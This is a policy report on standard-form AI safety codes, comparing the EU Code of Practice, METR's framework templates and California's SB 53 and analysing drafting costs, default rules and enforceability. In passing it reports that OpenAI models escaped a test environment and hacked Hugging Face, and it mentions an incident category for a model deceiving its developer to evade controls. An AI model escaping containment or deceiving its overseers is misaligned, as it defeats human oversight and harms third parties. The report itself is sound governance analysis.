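# Standard-form safety codes as defaults for AI developer commitments

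## What is a standard-form safety code?

A standard-form safety code, or model code, is a ready-made set of safety commitments for many AI developers to adopt. A developer can adopt the text as written, adapt it or decline it. Most safety promises in the AI industry were instead drafted by individual companies, which used their own vocabulary and put the promises on their own websites.

Google has promised to assess models before release both in its own words and by agreeing to sign a shared code. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's own document on severe risks from its most capable models, includes the commitment "We conduct a critical capability assessment prior to the first external deployment" of a new frontier model. The second version is shorter and is, in effect, the title of Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*. The General-Purpose AI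 Code of Practice (the EU Code) is a voluntary text from July 2025 that independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 1.2, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, a company that signs must complete a full risk assessment "at least before placing the model on the market".

Google's sentence leaves out details that readers have to find elsewhere in the framework. The assessment compares a model with "critical capability levels", the minimum capabilities that Google thinks a model would need to cause severe harm. A footnote lets Google skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible body inside the company accepts the remaining risk. Later versions of a model need a fresh assessment only if their capabilities have grown materially and Google believes the growth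 could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. Google also says it may change its approach over time, so the sentence itself may change. Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework between May 2024 and April 2026.

The EU Code settles some of these questions in advance, in the same way for every signatory. It has a glossary and borrows further definitions from the AI Act. It also sets out a four-step assessment: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and if they are not, add safeguards and start again. But Measure 4.1 leaves each signatory to set its own risk levels and criteria for what is acceptable, and Commitment 1 requires it to write these down in its own framework. So a reader who wants to know whether a particular model would pass has to consult the company's framework.

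### How each company came to write its own

Documents like Google's are called frontier safety frameworks. A framework sets out how a developer assesses severe risks from its most capable models and how it will limit them, usually by naming a level of dangerous capability and the safeguards that must be in place once a model reaches it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces what followed. The first framework appeared in September 2023, two months after seven companies made looser voluntary pledges at the White House. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published one. METR found common elements in the twelve but calls each policy unique. Nine of the companies set capability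 thresholds, and eight state conditions under which they would halt development. Unlike most of the others, xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, while NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains of use.

### Terms

In this report, a *commitment* is any statement by a developer that it will do or refrain from something for safety, whether or not a court would enforce it. A standard-form code collects many commitments in one text, much as the model rules of conduct for lawyers do. *Standard safety terms* are smaller units, ready-made safety clauses for a contract or licence between identifiable parties.

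The *floor* is the least that a code or a law lets an adopter promise. For example, Measure 4.1 of the EU Code requires at least one of the risk levels a signatory defines to be above what its model has already reached. An *above-floor version* is a ready-made stricter text that an adopter may choose instead of the floor. Any developer can promise more than the floor in its own words, but with an above-floor version it doesn't have to draft the text itself.

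A *tier* is one of several graded versions of a code, and either the adopter's choice or the risk of the system decides which one applies. METR offers templates in two such grades. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is for a developer at the frontier, while METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* begins with preliminary, low-cost evaluations and suits companies whose models are not yet among the most capable. The EU Code has something similar. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only providers of the most advanced models, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that neither has nor plans such a model may sign the chapter anyway. For that company the chapter is an above-floor version. (The "systemic risk tiers" in the EU Code are a different thing. They are levels of risk that a model might reach, mostly defined by its capabilities,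 and not grades of the code.)

### Three meanings of "default"

A default is the text that applies unless someone chooses otherwise. But people use the word for at least three arrangements, which differ in what happens to a developer that does nothing.

METR's example framework is a default only in the drafting sense, meaning that its sample language stays in the document unless someone edits it. The framework consists of sample language and placeholders, which METR took mainly from the EU Code's safety chapter and released into the public domain. METR's *Published company policies* describes the drafts as illustrative and not as recommendations. A company that doesn't use the framework makes no commitments by default.

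A provider signs the EU Code by filling in a form and emailing it to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI. The Code does not apply to a company that doesn't sign, so strictly speaking it is not a default. It is called one because the AI Act binds providers either way, and those that don't sign must show compliance by some other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than the alternatives. A company can also sign only part of the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

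A default in the legal sense is a rule that the law applies unless a party opts out. In most of the United States, for example, a merchant who sells goods automatically warrants that they are fit for ordinary use, unless the seller validly disclaims the warranty. A seller who does nothing is therefore bound, whereas a template creates no obligation until someone adopts it. A mandatory rule differs from both because a company cannot opt out of it.

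If forty companies copied a template, that would show it was useful to companies that had already decided to write a safety code, but not that companies would leave a legal default in place or that a reluctant company would sign anything.

### Who receives the promise

The broadest audience for frontier safety frameworks is the public. Companies publish them on their websites, where anyone can read them without having signed an agreement.

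AI developers have made two kinds of promises to governments. The White House and Seoul pledges were voluntary public statements made at a government's invitation. Signatories of the EU Code take on reporting duties. They must give the AI Office unredacted access to their framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also submit a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, though the AI Office can allow a short delay. After a serious incident, they must normally submit an initial report within two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm. The public gets much less. Signatories must publish only summaries of the framework and model reports, and only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

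Business customers make their own agreements with developers, which outsiders rarely see. Klyman notes in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that custom contracts with cloud providers and other distributors often restrict use, but that it is unclear how far these contracts alter the developer's published policy. A weapons manufacturer might negotiate permission for a use that the published policy forbids, and regulators and the public would not know.

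In agreements with ordinary users, the user makes most of the promises. A developer's acceptable use policy lists what people may not do with a model, and users accept it by agreeing to terms of service or taking a licence. A licence term that forbids certain uses is called a behavioural-use clause. Here too, companies have written their own lists. Among the thirty developers whose policies Klyman compared, Stability AI listed more than 45 prohibited uses, while the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi listed a handful for its Falcon 180B model.

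### How a promise binds, and why many do not

A contract is the most familiar way to make a safety promise legally binding. If the promise is part of an agreement, the other party can sue when the developer breaks it. The parties can make an outside document part of their contract by naming it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference, so two lines in a contract can bring in a forty-page standard code. But a contract mainly protects the people who are party to it, and someone who reads a framework on a website has normally agreed nothing with the company. Enforceability also depends on which document contains the words. Klyman points out that model cards, the information sheets that developers publish alongside their models, are not enforceable contracts. A use that a model card describes as out of scope therefore does not have the same status as one that the licence prohibits.

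Consumer-protection law can give a voluntary pledge legal weight even without an agreement. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Reed Smith, a law firm, defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The White House pledges of 2023 had no enforcement mechanism, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) observed that the companies had made them in public, and that failing to keep them could expose a company to action under Section 5. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* went further, arguing that the Commission can enforce the pledges, though it conceded that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies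 leeway. It is hard to prove that a company deceived anyone when it promised only to prioritise something.

Regulators began using consumer-protection law against AI developers in earnest in the autumn of 2026. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that it wanted marketing materials as well as documents on safeguards and security incidents. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of misleading parents about how safe its chatbot is, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. California sued on 16 November over a July attack in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The state relies on a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California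 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These are allegations, and they cannot yet show how a court would read a safety framework. The California case also shows how much the wording of a promise matters, because the attack happened during testing and even a binding promise to test a model before release would not obviously have covered it.

A statute can turn a company's own promise into a legal duty by requiring the company to comply with it. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, places its fullest duties on developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier safety framework. The law lists topics that the framework must address, such as how the developer defines and assesses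 its capability thresholds, but leaves the content to the developer. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws that deal with safety frameworks.

Many promises fall outside all of this. In September 2026 technology executives signed voluntary commitments at the White House. When reporters asked President Trump whether the agreement was binding, he said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Other promises bind only until the company rewrites them. METR's index shows nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, and a company that openly changes its text before it changes its conduct has arguably misled no one. Even an enforceable term needs somebody to enforce it, and Klyman doubts that many people will be paid to enforce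 the standard licences that restrict how people use open models.

Signing a standard text does not by itself fix any of these weaknesses. If no one can sue to enforce a shared code and no law backs it, the code is as voluntary as a promise in a blog post. A standard text might, however, make it easier to establish what a company promised.

### The two questions

This report calls the cost of that work *specification cost*. It covers drafting, negotiating, reading and interpreting a commitment, but not carrying it out. Readers bear part of it, as the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons that METR collected in 2025 show. Anthropic's threshold was a model that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy such weapons. Microsoft's "high" level included meaningful help to a "medium-skilled" actor, such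 as someone with a science education. OpenAI's threshold was meaningful assistance to a "novice", measured against the tools available in 2021. To work out which company would act first, a reader has to decide whether the three descriptions cover the same kind of person.

The first question is whether a shared form reduces the work of specifying commitments. The Commission promises signatories a lighter burden, but this is a claim by the code's sponsor rather than a measurement, and each signatory to the EU Code must still write its own framework.

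The second is whether developers and customers adopt such a form when they have one. Easier drafting will only bring in companies for which drafting was the obstacle. When Google announced that it would sign the EU Code, it complained of possible departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Easier drafting would not address these objections, which concern what the Code might require Google to do. A code could be easy to specify and still attract few signatures, or it could attract many because it leaves the most burdensome terms blank.

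## Why might a shared form make commitments cheaper to specify?

When a company promises to keep a model's weights secure, someone there has to draft the promise. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. The security team and the lawyers may then negotiate the wording, and a large customer may ask for something stronger. Regulators, customers and researchers have to read the result and work out what the company has promised. If something later goes wrong, a court or regulator may have to interpret "secure" and decide whether the company broke its promise when an employee copied the weights to a laptop.

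A shared form could reduce the work of drafting, negotiating, reading and interpreting commitments. Drafters start from existing text, and negotiators argue only about the clauses they want to change. Readers learn the form once, and a ruling on what a phrase means helps everyone who has used it. But these benefits go to different people, which affects whether anyone will produce the form or use it.

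### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that twelve developers each spend 400 hours drafting a safety framework, and 50 outside readers each spend 20 hours on each framework. If someone first spends 2,000 hours writing a shared form, each developer needs 80 hours to adapt it, and each reader needs 20 hours to learn it and 3 hours for each developer's variant.

| Work | Hours with separate texts | Hours with a shared form |
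|---|---|---|
| Writing the form | 0 | 2,000 |
| Drafting or adapting by 12 developers | 4,800 | 960 |
| Learning the form, 50 readers | 0 | 1,000 |
| Reading 12 texts or variants, 50 readers | 12,000 | 1,800 |
| Total | 16,800 | 5,760 |

The form saves 11,040 hours, about two-thirds of the total. Readers save 9,200 of those hours. Developers save the other 1,840, which is the 3,840 hours they no longer spend drafting minus the 2,000 hours spent writing the form.

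Each developer that adopts the form saves 320 hours of drafting. At least seven must adopt it for these savings to make up for the time spent producing it, because six would save only 1,920 hours. If the time saved by readers also counts, three adopters are enough, even though readers must still study the other nine texts separately.

A standard text can also fit a company badly. A code written for models that run on the developer's own servers might require withdrawing a dangerous model, which a company that has published its weights for download cannot do. If each developer loses more than 920 hours to poor fit, the whole gain disappears. Developers would give up on the form well before that, though, because each saves only 320 hours even if the form is free. If each lost 500 hours, for example, every developer would prefer to write its own text, although developers and readers together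 would still save 5,040 hours by using the form.

The result depends heavily on how many people read these documents closely. With five readers instead of 50, the gain falls to 2,760 hours, and a poor fit that added more than 230 hours of work per developer would cancel that gain. The example also leaves out negotiation and interpretation, and it values everyone's hours equally.

### Why no single developer would pay for the form

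A developer that wrote the form alone would spend 2,000 hours to save 320, and its competitors could then copy the text for free. Goetz and Scott (1985), in *The Limits of Expanded Choice*, describe this free-rider problem for contract terms in general. They note that copyright is little help because, even where it protects a contract's wording, others may put the same idea into their own words. The first user also risks the failure of untested wording, and later users learn from that failure without bearing the loss.

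Readers have the same problem. If all twelve developers adopt the form, each of the 50 readers saves 184 hours, far too few to justify writing it alone. So the form needs a sponsor that serves many users or doesn't have to recover its costs. Goetz and Scott thought that trade organisations and law firms could partly fill this role. In AI, METR gave its template away and the European Commission sponsored the EU Code.

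### The cost of choosing the wrong words

The time spent drafting may be a smaller problem than the errors in what gets drafted. Goetz and Scott call the costs of drafting and negotiating "relatively insignificant" beside the cost of error, meaning that a text produces a result its writers did not intend. They did not measure this, but their account of how texts go wrong applies easily to safety promises.

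Words can be unclear. In an American case from 1960, a buyer and a seller disagreed about whether "chicken" included old stewing chickens, and trade custom did not settle the matter in the buyer's favour. A promise to assess a model before "deployment" could cause the same kind of dispute if the company first gives the model to a few business partners. Texts can also be incomplete. When CB radios became popular in the 1970s, American car insurers found that their policies excluded stereos but not these radios, so they had to pay for stolen ones until the policies came up for renewal. The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a similar gap in promises to test models before release. Two promises can also conflict, for example if a developer tells the public that it will shut down a dangerous model but promises a customer uninterrupted service.

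Standard terms reduce errors in wording because many people use them in many situations, which exposes the defects. A single company can't test its own wording in this way. Once courts have settled what a term means, a few words can replace a paragraph. In American sales law, for example, "as is" means that the buyer takes the whole risk of poor quality. AI safety has little shorthand of this kind. "Critical capability level", for instance, is Google's own term.

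A new safety code doesn't have these advantages at first. Its wording becomes reliable only after someone with authority has settled disputes about what it means. That may never happen if nobody can enforce a voluntary code. The EU Code has a better chance because the AI Office receives all signatories' frameworks and could develop consistent readings of the shared terms.

This theory fits public pledges less well than contracts in which a customer bargains for a safety clause and both sides want to know what they have agreed. Goetz and Scott assume that two parties already understand each other and only need words that record their agreement accurately. But a developer that publishes a safety framework writes it alone and may benefit from being unclear. If it chose a word like "prioritise" for the leeway it gives, it has no use for an easier way to be precise.

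### What happens when a developer departs from the form

Goetz and Scott think a standard text makes it harder to say something different. They therefore reject the argument, often made by advocates of standard terms, that such terms can only help because typical parties save time and anyone else can write something different. They call this argument the Expanded Choice postulate.

A reader has to decide whether a company's own words add to the standard term or replace it, and courts have made mistakes in both directions. In one case, a contract let the seller pass on rising costs up to a ceiling. When costs rose far more than anyone had foreseen, the seller asked to be excused from the contract, but the court inferred from the ceiling that the seller had accepted this risk. In another, a contract stated a price and quantity, and the court allowed evidence of trade custom to show that both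 were only estimates.

Suppose a developer adopts a code requiring "appropriate" security and adds the sentence "We encrypt our model weights." The developer may have meant to promise encryption in addition to other appropriate measures, but a court could conclude that encryption is the only measure the developer considered appropriate. A form can prevent this ambiguity by giving adopters fixed phrases for adding to its terms and for replacing them. Without such phrases, the invented example's estimate of three hours per variant seems optimistic, although the average variant would have to take more than 21 hours to cancel the gain.

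Companies may also keep standard wording they know is inaccurate. In a 1983 letter to a computer magazine, the head of a small software company explained that its licence was so restrictive because it had borrowed the wording from Digital Research, which had used it to win lawsuits against pirates. Most software companies were more lenient in practice, the writer said, but kept the tested wording to avoid legal fees. An AI developer might copy a standard safety clause for the same reason while following a different procedure internally. Readers would save time but learn less about what the company does.

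### What should apply when a developer says nothing?

No text covers every situation, so some rule has to fill the gaps. As FindLaw, a legal reference site, points out, even refusing to enforce incomplete contracts would be a default rule, because it would determine what happens when a contract doesn't address a situation.

The obvious way to choose a default is to pick the term most parties would have wanted. This majoritarian default saves most parties from writing the term themselves. If most developers would agree to reassess a model after a major update, a code can include that requirement, and only developers who want something different need to write their own term.

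Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that the law should sometimes set a penalty default, a term that at least one party would not want, to make that party speak up. Their best-known example is a rule from an English case of 1854, in which a carrier was late in delivering a broken mill shaft for repair and the mill stood idle. The carrier did not have to pay for the mill's lost profits because it had not been told that a delay would cause them. The rule gives a customer with unusually high losses a reason to warn the carrier, which can then take more care or charge more.

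A code for AI developers could require a full risk assessment for every release, even one to a handful of trusted testers, unless the developer states an exception. A developer that wanted Google's exemption for low-risk releases would have to claim it openly. That developer would have more drafting to do, but its commitments would be easier to read, because readers could look for the stated exceptions and take the rest as standard.

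Penalty defaults don't always get developers to disclose information. A developer that believes its models are riskier than its competitors' might accept an inconvenient default without objecting, because asking for an exception would draw attention to the risk. And if the code is voluntary, a developer that dislikes the default can decline the whole code.

### Past users and future users

A form also becomes more valuable when other companies use it. *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner, 1996) separates the benefits of past use from those of future use in company charters and bond contracts, where a firm can often choose between a common term and one written for its own circumstances.

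Past use of a contract term produces learning benefits. Earlier users have found the drafting errors, courts may have ruled on the term, and investors already know it. A developer that adopted a well-used safety code would gain from the mistakes of earlier adopters, and its customers' lawyers would already have read the code. These benefits go only from earlier users to later ones, so each developer has some reason to let others go first.

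The network benefits of a shared code come from the companies that will use it in the future. If many developers are still using the same code in five years, auditors and lawyers will specialise in it, and regulators will publish decisions about it. All users will gain from this, whenever they joined. But a developer has to decide now whether to adopt the code, and its decision depends partly on what it expects other developers to do, so a good code can fail because developers expect it to.

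The same forces can keep a bad term in use. Kahan and Klausner describe terms that were poor from the start, terms that have become outdated, and terms that suit most firms but that others adopt even though a different term would serve them better. Clients find drafting hard to judge and tend to judge lawyers by how things turn out, so a cautious lawyer may choose the standard term for its more predictable results, even when a tailored term would serve the client better. If most developers adopted the same safety code, this would therefore not prove that the code had saved them anything, because their lawyers might simply have felt safer with it.

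### Precise rules and open standards

Drafters must also decide how precise a form should be. They can write a rule, such as "report a serious incident within five days", or an open standard, such as "take appropriate security measures" or a duty to use "state of the art" methods. An open standard is easy to write because drafters can agree on the wording without agreeing on what it requires, but each reader must later decide what was appropriate for a particular company at a particular time.

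Vague terms are sometimes a sensible choice. Goetz and Scott observe that parties promise "best efforts" when they can't foresee the situations that will arise, and leave a judge or an arbitrator to decide what the promise requires. AI developers have the same reason to be vague. A code that named a specific test for dangerous capabilities could be out of date within months, whereas "state of the art" changes with the field. But anyone checking compliance must find out what the best methods were on the relevant date, and experts may disagree.

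A shared form makes precision more worthwhile because its drafters do the work once for every company that uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing "appropriate" with an exact requirement takes 300 hours and saves each reader one hour per company. If one company with 50 readers does this alone, it spends 300 hours to save 50. If twelve such companies share the form, the same 300 hours of work saves 600.

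However, an exact requirement has to suit all twelve companies, and a rule written for the largest developer may be absurd for the smallest. Drafters who want many signatures will be tempted to write "appropriate" wherever the companies disagree. The form then saves drafting time, but readers and regulators still have to do most of the interpreting. One compromise is to keep the general standard and list some measures that will always satisfy it. A company can then follow the list and know that it complies, or use a measure it thinks is better and defend that choice under the general standard.

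### The costs that stay the same

A shared form doesn't make a commitment cheaper to carry out. A developer that promises to test for dangerous capabilities still needs staff, computing power and outside experts to run the tests. It also has to protect its weights against theft, and if it has promised not to release a model that fails, it loses the revenue from that model. These costs could easily be much larger than the cost of the 320 hours of drafting saved in the invented example.

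A clearer text can make a promise more expensive to keep. A company that has promised "appropriate" testing can cut back when money is short and argue that the remaining tests were appropriate. That is harder if the form lists the tests. A developer might therefore reject a form because it is clear.

### Has anyone measured the savings?

The closest thing to a test comes from the bond market. Kahan and Klausner (1997), in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*, studied event risk covenants, which protect bondholders if an event such as a takeover damages the borrower's credit. These clauses became common in the late 1980s, so Kahan and Klausner could follow how the terms evolved. They found "moderate to strong support" for the idea that firms benefited from using the same terms as others and that changing terms was costly. They also found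 that underwriters, the banks that bring bonds to market, significantly influenced which terms firms chose. These findings are evidence that shared use matters, but they don't measure how many hours or dollars a standard clause saves.

The prevalence of standard terms doesn't show how much they save. *The Strategy of Boilerplate*, a law review article, notes that they appear to be just as common in large deals between well-advised parties, who can afford to tailor their contracts. If the main purpose of standard terms were to save money on drafting, those deals should contain fewer of them. The article's examples include the clauses in government bonds that required every creditor to agree to a change, which long remained in use even though many people thought them inefficient.

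Start-up finance has a form closer to a safety template. In 2013 Y Combinator, an investor in young companies, published the SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity". An investor pays now and receives shares in a later funding round. The two sides usually negotiate little beyond the amount and a cap on the valuation at which the money converts into shares. Y Combinator says the form saves legal fees and negotiating time. That is plausible, but Y Combinator wrote the form, and we couldn't confirm the savings by counting the start-ups that use it. A better test would compare legal bills for similar investments with and without the form. The analogy with AI is also imperfect, because the main blank in a SAFE is a number that both sides understand, while the blanks in a safety code may include the level of risk at which a developer should stop.

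No one appears to have published a measurement of what it costs to specify AI safety commitments, with or without a shared form. The nearest evidence comes from interviews about the cost of drafting model licences. Official estimates of what an AI code costs companies would help only if they separated drafting from testing and security work. Even then, they would leave out readers' time, which accounts for most of the saving in the invented example. Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Developers could record the hours they spend on their next framework and whether they began with a template. Researchers could ask readers the same questions about standard and custom frameworks and compare the speed and accuracy of their answers.

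## What do existing model codes specify, and what do they leave open?

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code sets out what a signatory must do. METR's example framework turns many of those duties into sentences that a developer could publish under its own name. Together they give fairly exact wording for procedures, roles and deadlines, but much less detail on how dangerous a model has to be before the company must stop.

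### The ten commitments

The AI Act, which underlies the chapter, requires the companies behind the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but doesn't spell out how. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Act relatively vague on this point. A systemic risk is, roughly, a large-scale harm that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In a statement the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

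The chapter divides its ten commitments into numbered measures. Under Commitment 1, a signatory writes a safety framework, implements it and keeps it up to date. Commitments 2 to 4 cover identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. Commitment 5 deals with safety mitigations, such as filtering a model's outputs, and Commitment 6 with security against theft and leaks. A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The last four commitments concern reports on each model, responsibilities inside the company, serious incidents and record-keeping.

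Appendices and a glossary add detail, though unevenly. The glossary defines "non-state external threats" as attackers comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, which is specific enough for a security team to plan against. It defines "appropriate", a word that appears throughout the chapter, as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which gives a company little help in judging whether its testing was appropriate.

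### From a list of risks to a decision

A company that wants to release a new model in the EU first lists the risks the model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and works out which are systemic. Whatever it concludes, it must also assess four risks named in the chapter: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each risk, the company then writes scenarios of how the harm might happen.

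Next, the company analyses each risk. It gathers outside information, for example from incident databases and expert interviews, and tests the model. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the relevant criminals would. The company must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no more dangerous than one that already counts as safe or an early search found nobody qualified. According to the chapter, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. The company uses this evidence to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The estimate can be a range of percentages and a sum in euros, or a single word such as "moderate".

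The company then compares the results with its own framework's risk tiers. It adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something or users find a way round the safeguards, then decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead only if they are. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

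This rule covers development and use as well as release, so it is broader than a promise to test a model before putting it on the market. But the company writes the test that determines whether the rule applies. The chapter doesn't set a maximum probability for a catastrophe or a size for the safety margin, and it doesn't explain how to combine separate risks into an overall one. As a result, two companies with similar models could follow every step correctly and reach opposite decisions.

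### What the signatory has to write

Measure 1.1 lists what a framework must contain, much of which only the company can supply. The company must name the points during development at which it will run quick tests, and say why it chose them. It must describe and justify its risk tiers and outline the safeguards for each one. It must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far, and explain whether governments or other outsiders have any say in its decisions. The company also sets a "Security Goal" under Measure 6.1, which states which attackers its defences should withstand.

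The chapter is more specific about roles. Measure 8.1 sets a general duty to define responsibilities clearly, then describes an arrangement that a company can adopt. A board committee oversees risk management. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates, and another executive, who runs neither, supports and monitors them. An internal auditor, or someone similar, tells the board whether the system works. A company that adopts this arrangement, adjusted to its risks, can presume that it has met the general duty.

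For security, Appendix 4 similarly lists measures such as a register of every device that stores a model's weights and encryption with at least 256-bit security. A company can depart from these measures if it meets the same objectives by other means and explains how in its report on the model. Both provisions combine an open standard with an example that satisfies it. The drafters could probably supply these examples because companies in other industries have had audit committees and encryption for decades. There are no similarly established thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities.

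Reporting duties leave companies the least to write themselves, because they can copy the numbers straight into their procedures. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Its report on each model must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation.

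### A form with blanks to fill in

The EU Code also contains a form for providers to fill in, the Model Documentation Form. It belongs to the Transparency chapter, which covers general-purpose models, not only the most advanced ones. The provider enters the model's name, release date, size, architecture, input and output types, licence and training data sources, along with the computing power and energy used in training. The form marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model, so the provider doesn't have to work out who should receive what. Providers may record the same information in another format.

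The company can fill in most of the blanks with facts it already has or can calculate. An engineer can look up the number of parameters, and a reader can compare it with another company's. Some entries need a paragraph, such as the reasons for the main design choices, but no entry requires the provider to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. In this respect the form resembles the SAFE used by start-up investors.

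### METR's example framework

The safety chapter has no fill-in form for a framework, and METR's template is an unofficial attempt at something close to one. METR wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary frontier developer, so much of it consists of promises that begin with "We will". The version of 18 November 2025 (the date on its cover, although its changelog gives 26 November) has eight parts:

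1. *Risk assessment and mitigation process* covers timing, the choice of risks, risk tiers and the decision whether to proceed.
2. *Safety and security mitigations* lists safeguards and their known weaknesses.
3. *Standards for model evaluations* deals with testers' qualifications, resources and methods.
4. *Post-market monitoring* explains how the company watches a model after release and gives outside evaluators access to it.
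5. *Safety and security model reports* sets out what the company reports on each model and on its internal use of models.
6. *Risk responsibility* assigns roles and covers resources, workplace culture and serious incidents.
7. *Transparency* covers record-keeping and publication.
8. *Updating this framework* explains when the company will review the document.

A colour key at the front shows the source of each passage. One colour marks text based on the AI Act or on the EU Code's specific list of what a framework must contain. A second marks text based on the Code's broader requirement to describe the company's processes, which METR takes to mean explaining how the company will meet Commitments 2 to 6. A third marks text from California's SB 53, and a fourth marks everything METR did not derive directly from these sources, such as example methods and good practice.

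A lawyer who wants to shorten the template can use the key to distinguish what a law or code requires in the framework from what METR added. But deleting METR's additions isn't always safe. Some describe duties that a signatory must carry out but doesn't have to describe in its framework. Others describe best practice, which matters because Commitment 1 requires a "state-of-the-art" framework.

The template saves the most legal work where European and Californian rules overlap. Its list of incident deadlines starts with SB 53's 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and continues with the EU Code's deadlines of two to fifteen days. METR also drew on SB 53 to add damage of more than $1 billion to the two-day category, and to add an entry for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A company subject to both sets of rules would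 otherwise have to reconcile the two lists itself.

For some parts of its template, METR had little legal text to draw on. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. METR notes that the law doesn't specify what those assessments should contain, so the template offers an outline. For example, it suggests reporting how many employees can use unreleased models and what share of computing power goes to projects that are secret even within the company.

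A signatory that published METR's template unchanged would be relying on a document that METR itself considers inadequate. "We do not believe it is state-of-the-art," METR writes in its cover note, adding that it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels and that the text may not fully comply with the Code or SB 53. In a milder note to the August version, METR wrote that the text might not fully comply with the Code and did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

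The template uses bracketed notes and dotted blanks to mark what the company has to write. It proposes a quick round of tests at every doubling of "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method, followed by a placeholder for the company's justification of its chosen testing points. The forecast of when models will reach the next tier has headings for the probability, assumptions and reasons, with dotted blanks beneath them. For harmful manipulation, the template lists safeguards such as publishing the instructions that the company gives its model, but the tier that would trigger them is blank.

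### One clause, from duty to text

The template's section on cyberattacks shows how a company can write a duty from the EU Code into its framework. Measure 4.1 requires the company to define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. The company may use other criteria for some risks, but not for the four that the chapter names, which include cyberattacks. Measure 1.1 also requires the framework to outline the safeguards for each tier.

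METR's first cyber tier covers models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. Because this would be hard to measure directly, METR adds a test in which a model reaches the tier if, after testers have drawn out its best performance, it can solve "with 50% reliability" challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

The template then lists safeguards and when each one starts. Before development begins, the company must meet SL3, a security level from the research organisation RAND that aims to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model's weights. Before release, it must verify the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced cyber abilities. The template suggests sending requests from unverified users to a weaker model. The company must also monitor for criminal use and make its best effort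 to train the model to refuse harmful requests and to filter what gets through.

METR's version dated 13 August 2025 already included the eight-hour test, as its only cyber tier. According to the changelog, METR made the tiers in that version more specific because the Code requires measurable ones. In November METR kept the test as tier 1 and added a tier 2 for challenges that take an expert 40 hours. Tier 2 comes with stronger security, tighter vetting of users and advance warning to government cybersecurity agencies. A developer whose models can already pass the eight-hour test needs a higher tier, such as this one, to satisfy Measure 4.1.

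Even this wording leaves a developer a lot to decide, including which challenges count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves six out of ten eight-hour challenges in attacking websites but two out of ten in breaking encryption. Its success rate is 40% on all twenty challenges, which is below the tier's threshold, but 60% on the website challenges alone, which is above it. The choice of challenges could therefore determine whether the company must restrict its model.

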